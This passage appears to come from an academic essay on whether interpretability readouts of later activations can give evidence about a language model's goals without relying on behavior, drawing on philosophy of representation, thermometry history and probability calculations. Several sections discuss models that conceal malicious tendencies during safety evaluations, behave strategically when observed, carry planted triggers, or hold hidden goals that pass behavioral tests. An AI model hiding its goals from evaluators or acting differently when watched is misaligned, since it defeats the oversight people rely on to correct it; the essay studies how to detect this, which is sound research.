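Training minimizes εL plus the usual loss for producing the predicted output, where ε sets the weight of the penalty.

Grant and colleagues tried this on an existing experiment with a 7-billion-parameter language model. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance points must move to turn one cloud of activations into another. With a small ε, the divergence fell and the patches still produced the predicted outputs about as often as before.

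They also tested a modified penalty that applies only to the directions that carry the variables, using a small network trained on artificial activations with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Training on the modified penalty alone, without the loss for outputs, reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The patches produced the predicted class 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the standard method, so accuracy on the original task would barely have shown the difference in divergence.

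The difference mattered more when the researchers trained on one group of classes and tested on another, where the penalty gave better results. Across their runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. This suggests an internal measurement can predict failures the original output tests miss, though the evidence comes from a simple artificial task.

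The authors acknowledge that hidden pathways may remain even when divergence is reduced. The penalty treats harmless and harmful divergence alike, and they have no general way to tell the two apart. The penalty also depends on labels, because to compute h*, the researcher must already have a hypothesis about the variables and sort ordinary inputs by their values. A mistaken hypothesis would therefore produce mistaken targets.

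An average of ordinary activations can also be an unnatural state. In the four-input example, the average of A1 and A2 is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are then zero, so the network doesn't classify the average A state as A. A patch that matched this target perfectly would have zero divergence under the penalty but fail to produce the intended class.

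## What fixes the meaning of a later state

A researcher has to label a later activation, for example as "true" or "this is a test", to say what it represents. Williams and colleagues point out that the word "feature" blurs a distinction philosophers usually make between a vehicle, the internal state itself, and its content, what the state represents. Interventions change vehicles and readouts measure them, while labels assign content. Researchers have four kinds of grounds for assigning a label.

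| Ground for the label | Example | Does it need the model's outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs on which the state is active | A head attends to earlier copies of a word, even in random text | No |
| The state's effect on outputs | Adding a direction makes the word "soccer" more likely | Yes |
| The weights that connect it to other parts of the network | A neuron's input weights match the embeddings of city names | Not if the researcher traces the weights back to the embeddings |
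| Its causal relations to other internal states | Patching one head moves a later head's attention | No, but the other states need labels too |

A researcher can study weights without running the model. For example, multiplying a first-layer neuron's input weights by each token's embedding gives a rough list of the words that excite the neuron. Deeper in the network, the weights connect one internal state to another, so the researcher has to trace them back to the embeddings or forward to the unembedding matrix to reach something with a known meaning. Causal relations have the same limitation, because a researcher who learns that state A raises state B still knows little about A's content if nobody knows what B represents.

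### What a firing pattern leaves open

Most labels for a model's internal states are based on its inputs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses an attempt by Azaria and Mitchell to find a language model's beliefs by training probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were very accurate on the original data, which contained no negations, but they hadn't learned to detect truth in general. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" in earlier work, accuracy on a dataset of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

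Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but other confusions are harder to remove. Researchers need statements whose truth they already know, and for these statements "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Disputed statements might separate these labels, but researchers don't know which of them are true.

Two labels can also describe the same facts. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labeled the squares as black or white, or as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. The two descriptions contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, so the results differ because of how the model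 encodes the board.

A feature's firing pattern is also a poor guide to its effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested the common practice of finding features by how closely their activity tracks some behavior and then changing those features to influence the behavior. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed this probability. Setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although that was a much smaller edit. The researchers chose this example after their main analysis, but the broader results point the same way. Across four models, the gradient of the output correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where removal had an effect.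 Predictions from probes were correct in only 17–35%. (A coin would do better. One likely reason is that these probes read only the last token, so they predict no change when a feature is active only earlier in the prompt.)

Guo and colleagues also prove that ordinary activations and outputs do not, in general, determine what an intervention will do. Suppose h₂ is zero on every prompt in a dataset. The functions

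F(h) = h₁ and F(h) = h₁ + 100h₂

then fit the data equally well, but adding 1 to h₂ changes the output by 0 in one case and by 100 in the other. A researcher with access to the network can compute the gradient and tell the two apart, so this is a limit on passive observation and not on internal measurement.

These experiments measured effects on outputs and did not score the wording of labels. But Guo and colleagues cite several earlier studies as finding that evidence from a feature's activations and from its effects on outputs rarely coincide. This supports Joshi and colleagues' caution about labels.

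For an internal readout, the input-based label is often the relevant label. If a "plural subject" feature becomes more active after a patch, the researcher infers that the network is now in a state like the one it enters on sentences with plural subjects. This inference assumes that the feature still tracks the same thing under intervention. In an off-distribution state it may not, even if the label was correct on all ordinary text.

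### Carrying information and being used

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state gets its content from its causes or from its uses. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske started from the idea that a state carries information about whatever it reliably indicates, as smoke does about fire. By his definition, a signal carries the information that something is the case only if the probability that it is the case, given the signal, is 1. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, a state can't carry false information in this sense. If representing were only carrying information, misrepresentation would be impossible.

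Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) therefore made representation depend also on how a state is used. On this account, a state represents a condition if learning gave the state control over some movement *because* it indicated that condition. The state then has the function of indicating the condition, and it can fail to do so.

Ruth Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989), like her earlier work, focuses on the state's consumer, the mechanism that responds to it. The state's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to do what natural selection preserved it for. The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. The state that triggers the snap responds equally to a fly and a lead pellet, so its firing pattern fits "small dark moving thing". But on Millikan's account it means food, because snapping helps the frog only when there is food to catch.

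Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas that many such accounts share into tests for language models. By these tests, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

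A probe can test the information criterion. Suppose half of the sentences in a dataset have singular subjects and half have plural ones, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each subject's number. If a probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the subject's number.

To test whether a system uses the information an activation carries about a property, the researcher alters the activation so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, leaves other information intact, and checks whether the system's output gets worse. For example, a model filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" should normally give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it relies on the activation's information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the alteration should make the two words roughly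 equally probable. An activation misrepresents the property when it causes the rest of the network to treat, for example, a singular subject as plural.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. The objection matters for internal readouts because a researcher who measures a feature in a new experiment often relies on a label from a different task.

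Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a more demanding label, belief:

- **Accuracy:** the state should usually be right about claims where there is good reason to expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts should fit together logically and should not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it should work across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
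- **Use:** the model should use the state, as it would a belief, in determining its output.

A state can meet these criteria to different degrees, and the more fully it does, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Evidence that a model uses such a state comes from interventions. In one experiment, Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, switched the internal states that seemed to encode truth and falsity, and measured the probabilities of the words "True" and "False".

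Whether a system uses a representation is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Editing a subject from singular to plural should change the verb predictably. But, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, an honest system and a deceptive one would both do better with more accurate beliefs, yet they would say different things. A researcher therefore also needs to know something about the system's aims to predict what effect a belief should have.

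### Must the chain of users end in an output?

A feature could be active on exactly those texts that mention a city, yet have no effect on anything later in the network. An account based only on information would count it as a representation, because it carries information about cities. But it would fail Harding's test of use and the corresponding test for belief. I think both verdicts are reasonable answers to different questions. A researcher could rely on the feature to find texts about cities, but it can't explain anything the network does.

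Suppose a later head responds to the feature by attending to the city's name, but the head's output never affects the prediction. An internal readout would show that the feature influences the head. But by Harding's test, the network doesn't use the information, because removing it doesn't make the network's output worse.

Harding's definition requires only a system that maps inputs to outputs and a measure of which outputs are better, so one could try to apply the test to a smaller system that ends at the head. But someone would first have to specify what the head is supposed to do, because otherwise an attention pattern can't be judged right or wrong the way a next-word prediction can.

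Training offers one way to specify what a later state means. Gradient descent adjusts weights according to their effect on the loss, which in ordinary language-model training depends only on the model's predictions. If a head improved predictions by attending to cities, training would have strengthened that response, which could give the head a function in roughly Millikan's sense. The head would keep this function even on a prompt where it doesn't affect the prediction. If the head never affected any prediction during training, gradients from the loss would not have shaped its response to cities.

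On this view, the chain of users must have reached an output at some point during training, but need not reach one when the researcher takes the measurement. The view depends on treating gradient descent as analogous to natural selection. Harding also notes that models go through several stages of training with different objectives, so it is unclear which stages count.

Williams and colleagues take the stronger position that internal structure is explanatory only once researchers have confirmed that it matters through its effects on the system's outputs. This seems right for explaining the system's behavior, but it is too strong a requirement for the narrower claim that one component affects another.

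Philosophers of mind had an earlier version of this disagreement. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts two versions of the problem of working out what a stranger believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behavior, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person. Researchers who can inspect a network's activations and weights are closer to the situation Lewis described. Herrmann and Levinstein fall between the two. They look for beliefs inside the model because they doubt that its behavior alone will reveal stable ones, but they still require the internal state to guide the model's outputs.

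### States defined by what the model might say

For some internal states, the connection to outputs is part of the definition. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a search for states that a model is in a position to put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the stream at the final layer, on average:

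J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "soccer" is, to a first approximation, the one that most increases the model's average tendency to say "soccer" now or later. To read an activation, the researchers score it against each direction and list the tokens with the highest scores.

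The label for such a direction is the token it promotes, so nobody has to inspect texts and guess one. The label therefore comes entirely from the direction's average effect on outputs across other texts, not from what the model says when the researcher takes the reading. In one experiment, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at deeper layers, "seven", although the model wrote neither word. In another, the researchers added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message. The model did not start writing about lightning, but it named lightning when it came to report an implanted thought.

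Gurnee and colleagues built the lens from effects on output tokens, so they expected it to predict what the model reports. They were more surprised to find that the same states also take part in unspoken reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the "France" state is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Several internal processes can therefore use the same state, though the evidence for this still includes the model's answers.

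The lens misses some information that the model uses. When the researchers asked the model for the next word of a passage that called for the past tense, it gave a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when they asked the model about the time of the events. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the property the word describes.

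A word's appearance also doesn't show what attitude the model has toward it. Telling the model to ignore a topic made the topic appear more often than giving no instruction did, but less often than telling the model to think about it. As Chalmers points out, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

This ambiguity matters for safety. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens during safety evaluations. By themselves, these words could reflect a belief that the scenario is fake, a suspicion that it is, or an instruction to pretend. The researchers also report that removing such states could expose malicious tendencies the model had concealed. This is better evidence that the model was treating the scenario as a test, because it comes from how the model used the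 state.

### The same inputs, different uses

Two states can be active on exactly the same inputs and still do different things. Gurnee and colleagues provided an example when they tested whether their states have a special role in verbal reports. They recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about soccer", and did the same for many other concepts. From each activation they subtracted the average over a set of other concepts, then split the result into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. Both parts came from the same activation on the same prompt, so the input can't justify labeling only one of them "soccer".

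They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they tried to replace its choice with another item by swapping either the lens part or the remainder. Swapping the lens part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's effect fell to zero when they also held the relevant lens readings at their original values, so even that small effect had passed through later states that the lens can read.

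The lens part typically accounts for 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, which makes it roughly a quarter as long as the remainder. The researchers scaled both parts to the same length before swapping them, so the comparison measures how effective each part is per unit of length and makes the lens part's ordinary contribution look larger than it is. The comparison still separates two states that a label based on the input would treat as the same. The remainder may well be about soccer too, but the model hardly uses it to name the sport.

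Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem for belief. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. An engineer who doubts that a beam is weak may still accept that it is and add a support. In a model, the two states could be active on the same sentences, and both would influence what the model says. Researchers can separate them by varying the practical stakes, which affect acceptance, and the evidence, which affects belief.

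They conclude that probes are too coarse to draw this distinction, and that researchers should start from behavior in varied contexts. The case for varied contexts is convincing, but it doesn't require measuring behavior in each one. A researcher can change the stakes or the evidence in a prompt and record the internal state instead of the answer. To find out what the state is used for, the researcher can also patch it and see which later states change.

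### Swapping the labels

If every internal state gets its meaning from its relations to other internal states, even a complete causal graph can't settle all the labels. This follows from an argument the mathematician Max Newman made in 1928. Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world, not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. For any three objects a, b and c, we can define a relation that holds only from a to b and from b to c, so any three objects form a chain under some relation. Saying that a structure exists, without specifying the relation or the objects, tells us little more than how many objects there are.

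A network's causal graph contains more information than a purely abstract structure, because interventions show which states affect which others. But Newman's problem returns when someone tries to infer what the states represent from the graph alone.

| Input values | Unit's value | If 1 means "true" | If 0 means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
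| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The unit computes "and" under the first labeling and "or" under the second. Every causal relation is the same in both cases, so a researcher could not determine which labeling is right through any intervention inside this network.

The coherence criterion for belief runs into the same difficulty. One requirement is that the model's confidence in a sentence and in its negation should add up to 1:

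p(not A) = 1 − p(A)

Swapping the labels "true" and "false" replaces p with 1 − p, and the equation still holds. Conjunctions can distinguish the two labelings, because a coherent believer is never more confident of "A and B" than of A, and the swap reverses this inequality. But to use this test, the researcher has to know which sentences contain the word "and", which is a fact about the inputs.

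Even logical coherence doesn't single out truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "true in some other possible world" is just as coherent as "true". A state that consistently represented a world where Paris is in Italy could pass every test of logic. Ruling it out requires checking the state's accuracy against sentences whose actual truth is known.

Something outside the network's internal relations must therefore fix the labels, but it doesn't have to be the model's output. If the unit's inputs equal 1 on true sentences and 0 on false ones, the unit computes "and" regardless of the model's output. The output could also fix the labels, for example if a value of 1 made the word "True" more likely.

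In a text model, tying a state's meaning to inputs or outputs connects it directly to words, and to the world only through those words. Some theories hold that a state's role within the system determines its content. Harding makes the related point that, to account for content about the world, these theories must either add a separate account of reference or count roles that extend beyond the model. The connection between the token "Paris" and the city, for example, depends on the people who use the word.

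Labeling a state by the inputs that produce it also shows only what the state tracks, which is enough for labels like "plural subject" or "mentions a city". A label like "intends to comply once nobody is checking" requires evidence about the state's effects as well as its causes, because an intention differs from a belief about the same event in what it leads the system to do.

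## Does measuring later activations escape dependence on behavior?

A researcher who measures a later activation still has to say what it represents, and finding out often means going back to the model's outputs. The deferral argument turns this into a general objection to internal readouts as evidence about goals:

1. A change in a later state supports a claim about a system's goals only if the state has a label.
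2. Researchers established the label from behavior.
3. Evidence that rests on such a label depends on behavior.

The conclusion is that internal readouts postpone the dependence on behavior without removing it.

The claim that measuring later activations depends on behavior can be read in two ways. The weaker reading is that someone had to look at outputs at some point before the measurement, and the premises support this fairly well. The stronger reading is that the measurement can't reveal anything that outputs would not, so it fails wherever behavioral tests fail. The premises don't imply this stronger claim, which matters more for safety because people turn to internal measurements when they suspect that a system behaves well only during tests.

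### Five roles for behavior

Behavior can enter an experiment in several ways, and not all of them involve labels.

| Role of behavior | Example | Can researchers do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting components | Wang and colleagues chose 26 heads by their effect on the logit difference | Yes, for example by searching for vectors that most change a later layer |
| Scaling the measurement | Duan divided side effects by the size of the change in the logits | Yes, although every measure of distance involves some choice |
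| Labeling | A direction gets the label "soccer" because it makes that word more likely | Sometimes |
| Checking the result | Researchers test whether a circuit reproduces the model's answers | Partly, by predicting other internal states |
| Persuading others | A company withdraws a model after seeing it do something harmful | That depends on the audience |

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head through its effect on outputs, then patches it and sees a later head's attention weight fall by 0.3. That measurement is correct regardless of how the researcher found the head. But a researcher who selects components by their effect on outputs will overlook states that affect the output only outside the tested prompts. A hidden goal could easily involve such states, like the dormant changes in Grant and colleagues' example.

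Scaling affects which interventions look large, but not whether a patch moved the later state. A wrong label is a more serious problem because it makes the conclusion wrong even when the measurement is perfect, so the deferral argument is mainly about labeling.

### Claims that need a label

Claims about causal structure alone, such as the claim that patching one head changes where a later head attends, don't need labels. An unusual reading can also serve as a warning without a label, but a damaged activation or a rare language might have caused it, so we can't infer anything about goals from the warning alone.

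To support a claim about a system's goal, a feature's label must describe both what the system represents and its attitude toward it. In an example from Chalmers, an AI system that represents a demographic group being denied loans might believe that this often happens or be trying to make it happen. The label "loan denials for this group" would fit the feature in either case.

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues that neuroscientists ran into a similar problem with mirror neurons. These neurons fire when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Researchers took the firing to mean that the monkey understood the other's intention. They mistook this interpretation for a result, because they had not run a separate behavioral test of whether the monkey understood anything.

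Intentions are hard to identify even when everyone agrees about the internal facts. The philosopher Iwan Williams asked whether certain states in language models count as intentions. One of his requirements is commitment, meaning that an intention should settle a question and resist reconsideration. In a study of rhyming couplets, a model that had apparently planned to end a line with "hat" was also influenced by the alternative "cat". Williams took this as evidence against commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind while carrying out a plan.

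How much behavior matters here also depends on what a goal is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, contrasts two philosophical traditions. Interpretationism holds that a system has a desire if attributing the desire best explains its behavior, and its kind of internal state is not directly relevant. According to representationalism, the system needs an internal state with the right content and the right role. On that view, an internal readout could measure the goal itself. But Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a state can count as a belief if it doesn't stably guide behavior across prompts, and the same question arises for goals.

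On both views, then, a claim about a system's goal is partly a claim about what the system would do. We can still support that claim with evidence other than the system's behavior. For example, engineers can measure a bridge's steel to support the claim that the bridge would collapse under 40 tons.

### Labels that come from inputs or weights

Researchers can label some states without using the model's behavior. For example, they can label a state "this is a test" by writing test-like and ordinary conversations and finding an activation that distinguishes them.

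The label may still be wrong. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method can't separate them. Similarly, tests might be shorter than ordinary conversations, or more often about dangerous subjects, so the activation could track length or danger instead. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. Long, realistic tests and short, contrived conversations that are not tests could help show what the activation tracks. Creating these requires control over the inputs, not observations of outputs.

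Inputs are less helpful for identifying goals, because two systems can receive the same information and want different things. Chalmers notes that theories based on what causes a state work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, while theories based on how a system uses a state often leave its content undetermined. Many philosophers therefore combine the two approaches.

Examining the weights doesn't help much either. Tracing a state forward to the unembedding matrix gives a rough list of the tokens it promotes, but we can infer little about a goal from those tokens. A system trying to gain access to a server might say "yes" in one conversation and "no" in another, both in pursuit of that goal.

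So most labels for goals probably require behavioral evidence, but that evidence can come from a different model or from the same model in a different situation. Whether this requirement limits what researchers can learn depends on how well the label carries over to the model and situation they are studying.

### What happened with thermometers

*Inventing Temperature*, a 2004 book by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, examines how scientists tested thermometers without relying circularly on the thermometers themselves. To know which liquid expands evenly as it warms, one needs to measure temperature, and to measure temperature one needs to know which liquid to trust. The problem was a practical one. NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* reproduce a comparison from the book, in degrees Celsius:

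| Mercury thermometer | Alcohol thermometer | Water thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three instruments give the same readings at the freezing and boiling points of water, where people calibrated them, but differ by up to 24 degrees in between. Instruments can therefore give the same readings on the calibration cases and still have large errors elsewhere.

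The nineteenth-century French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault made progress on this problem without finding an unquestionable starting point, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another under varied conditions. If they didn't, at least some of them had to be wrong, and he could establish this without knowing the true temperature.

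The earliest standard for temperature was bodily sensation. People first trusted instruments that roughly matched their feelings of warm and cold, and later used those instruments to correct the feelings. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which an imperfect standard helps people build a better one that can then correct it. The history of thermometry is a counterexample to the stronger version of the deferral argument, because the instruments depended on sensation for their initial justification but eventually revealed more than sensation did.

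People also measured temperatures beyond the range of existing thermometers. Josiah Wedgwood estimated the heat of furnaces from the shrinkage of clay pieces. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long an object took to cool. According to the NYU notes, Chang considers each of these alternatives as poorly established as Wedgwood's method, and says their main strength was their agreement with each other. Researchers who can't check a goal against behavior might similarly compare several internal methods. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a source of error, for example because the researchers calibrated all of them on the same models.

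The analogy has limits. Temperature obeys fairly simple laws, which made errors easier to find, and nobody knows whether goals in neural networks obey simple laws too. A furnace also doesn't change in response to how people measure it. If developers repeatedly train or select models to avoid a suspicious reading, they may end up with models that still have the goal but no longer produce the reading.

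### What a calibrated reading is worth

Suppose 10% of models of some kind have a particular hidden goal. A reading is positive for 90% of the models that have it (the hit rate) and for 10% of those that don't (the false-alarm rate). Among 1,000 models, 100 have the goal and 90 of them give a positive reading. Another 90 positive readings come from the 900 models without the goal. The probability that a model with a positive reading has the goal is therefore

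(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The probability has risen from 10% to 50% without anyone observing new behavior from the model. It would have stayed at 10% if the model had instead passed a behavioral test that every model passes, with or without the goal.

The hit and false-alarm rates came from models whose goals were known, and they may be worse in a new setting. If the hit rate falls to 60% and the false-alarm rate rises to 40%, the 1,000 models produce 60 correct positives and 360 false ones, so a positive reading has only about a 14% chance of being correct.

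| Rates in the new setting | Hits | False alarms | Probability after a positive reading | After a negative reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Degraded | 60% | 40% | 14% | 6.9% |
| Uninformative | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Equal chance of same or degraded | 75% | 25% | 25% | 3.6% |

The last row is for a researcher who doesn't know whether the calibration still holds. The answer after a positive reading is 25%, which is lower than the midpoint between 50% and 14%. A degraded instrument gives a positive reading for 42% of all models, compared with 18% if the calibration holds, so a positive reading lowers the probability that it still holds from 50% to 30%.

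Reducing false alarms helps more than increasing hits. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a positive reading would be correct only 53% of the time, even with a perfect hit rate. With a 90% hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for a positive reading to be correct 90% of the time.

A second instrument can also help if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two positive readings raise the probability to 90% at the original rates, but to only 20% at the degraded rates.

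The same arithmetic applies to interventions. The "reading" could be whether patching an early state changes a later one by more than some threshold. The calculation depends on how often this happens in models with the goal and in models without it.

### Evidence about transfer

In the best-documented failure, the truth classifiers' accuracy dropped to 40–60% on negated statements. A classifier that is right half the time on both true and false statements belongs in the uninformative row of the table. These results were observational because nobody altered the model's activations.

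Friedman and Duede review later work that was more successful. Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large models have a clear linear structure for truth and falsity that transfers across datasets. They also intervened on it and changed whether the model treated statements as true. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found two relevant directions instead of one. The first tracks truth in general, while the second also depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. A simplified version shows how this could make a classifier fail:

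| Statement | General direction | Negation-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no negation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| False, no negation | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, with negation | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, with negation | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Training a classifier only on sentences without negations doesn't favor either direction, so the classifier might learn to use their sum. It would then classify the training data perfectly but be useless on negated sentences. If it used only the negation-sensitive direction, it would get every negated sentence wrong. Training on both kinds of sentence solves this particular problem. Researchers can do that without using the model's outputs, because they know which sentences are true.

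In studies of the Othello model, probes identified the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. But as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a probe could in principle learn the rules of the game and compute the board from a record of the moves, even if the model never did. The researchers therefore edited the activations that seemed to encode a square. The model's moves then fit the edited board, which is good evidence that the model uses this information.

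Chalmers describes a less robust result. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it still didn't complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". The label "believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" predicted only some of the model's answers.

The evidence on deception is encouraging but harder to generalize. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probes detected a planted trigger, and their main result did not involve an intervention. Gurnee and colleagues intervened by removing states associated with words such as "fake", but they used the model's subsequent behavior to identify the malicious tendencies this could expose. Neither result gives a false-alarm rate for goals that arose by accident.

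Planted goals are useful for calibration because researchers know the right answer, but they may be unusually easy to detect. A model trained to follow one clear trigger could represent its goal more distinctly than a model whose goal emerged from many kinds of training, so researchers should probably treat hit rates from planted goals as optimistic estimates.

The interventions on truth, Othello, the Eiffel Tower and safety tests all measured effects on outputs. They show that a model uses a state, which helps us label that state. They provide less evidence that an intervention's effect on a *later activation* means the same thing in a new setting.

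### The case for starting with behavior

Krakauer and colleagues think neuroscientists should usually study behavior before its neural implementation. In their view, behavioral work provides understanding, while interventions on neurons test causality.

Krakauer and colleagues cite the example of a study by Jonas and Kording, who applied neuroscientific methods to a simulated microprocessor running three classic video games. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors, recorded activity and looked for patterns across the whole chip. The chip's design was already known, so they could check their conclusions, and the methods fell far short of recovering that design. Krakauer and colleagues argue that more data would not have helped without a hypothesis about what the processor has to do in the games.

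Their example of weakly electric fish shows how studying behavior can lead researchers to the right experiment. These fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they generate. For years, investigators applied distortions across the whole body, a pattern the fish treat as communication from other fish. Detailed study of how the fish hunt showed that prey cause much smaller, local distortions. When investigators imitated those, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that the earlier experiments had missed.

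Behavior alone has limits too, as another of their examples shows. Barn owls and gerbils both locate sounds in the dark, but they use different algorithms and circuits, so knowing that an animal can locate a sound doesn't tell a researcher which algorithm it uses.

Friedman and Duede apply this reasoning to language models. They recommend observing models in many contexts by varying the prompts, available tools, earlier conversation, and training or system instructions. They also recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. In one study they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views, for example on banning single-use plastics, and then gave them a related choice, such as which utensils to use. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Knowing about these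 shifts is useful before deploying a model, and the study found them without internal measurements.

The approach is weakest for the goals that motivate the deferral argument. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may behave strategically when it detects that it is being observed. If it does, passing a behavioral test is not severe evidence, because a model with a hidden goal would also pass. An internal reading with a 60% hit rate and a 40% false alarm rate isn't severe evidence either, but it slightly shifts the probability that the model has a hidden goal.

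It may also be unclear which contexts to test. In *But What Behavior?*, Froemke (2026) replies to Krakauer and colleagues that "natural behavior" may be impossible to define for generalists such as rodents and humans, which adapt to many environments. The same seems true of a general-purpose assistant, for which no list of contexts would be complete.

In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, the neuroscientist Buzsáki (2020) objects to taking terms from folk psychology and searching for the places in the brain that correspond to them, since the brain may not be organized along those lines. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, consider this too pessimistic and reject a research program driven mainly by the brain's physical implementation. Buzsáki's worry also applies to AI. Researchers who look for a "deception" direction assume that the network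 has a state matching the human concept. Using labels from behavior would not remove that assumption if people had used the same concept to sort the behavior.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about internal evidence. They say that behavioral evidence is much more limited for language models than for humans, but that researchers have "perfect internal access" to the models. Friedman and Duede respond that even perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for determining what a model desires. The two positions are closer than they sound, because researchers can have access to every activation without knowing what any of them represents.

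Internal access could still help explain why models often answer differently when someone slightly rephrases a question, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider a serious problem. The model may have no stable beliefs or goals, each conversation may involve a separate agent, or the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. The same answers could fit all three explanations. A later state that stayed constant while the answers varied would favor the third, provided the state's label held across the conversations.

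### Convincing other people

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that internal evidence of misalignment will have to rest at least partly on behavior to persuade decision-makers. He imagined a method that gets a model to report honestly what it expects to happen. The model reports that some action would have very bad consequences that are unlikely to be accidental, but humans can't understand how the action would lead to them, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts this would persuade a company to stop using the model, even if the method had strong theoretical and experimental support.

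He thinks internal methods could still be useful. They could help show whether a model that damaged a safety research project did so deliberately, and help researchers find inputs on which a model misbehaves. A robust method that takes little compute could also guide repeated changes to a model. He allows that malign reasoning decoded from a model's internals might be convincing if it also predicted the model's behavior.

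Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, was more optimistic about internal evidence in an essay on interpretability from the same year. He wrote that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to find definitive evidence of deception or power-seeking, since nobody can catch a model "red-handed" having such thoughts. Greenblatt took this to mean that interpretability could rally support without behavioral evidence. Amodei may instead have meant that researchers would use what they learned from the internals to produce behavioral evidence. This has worked in image recognition, where researchers used a classifier's internal features to predict that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale would make the classifier label it a shark.

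Several replies to Greenblatt distinguish persuading others from forming accurate beliefs. A researcher can reasonably change their beliefs based on evidence that a company or government would dismiss. Behavioral evidence doesn't guarantee a response either, and one reply claimed that strong examples of AI misbehavior had barely affected public debate so far.

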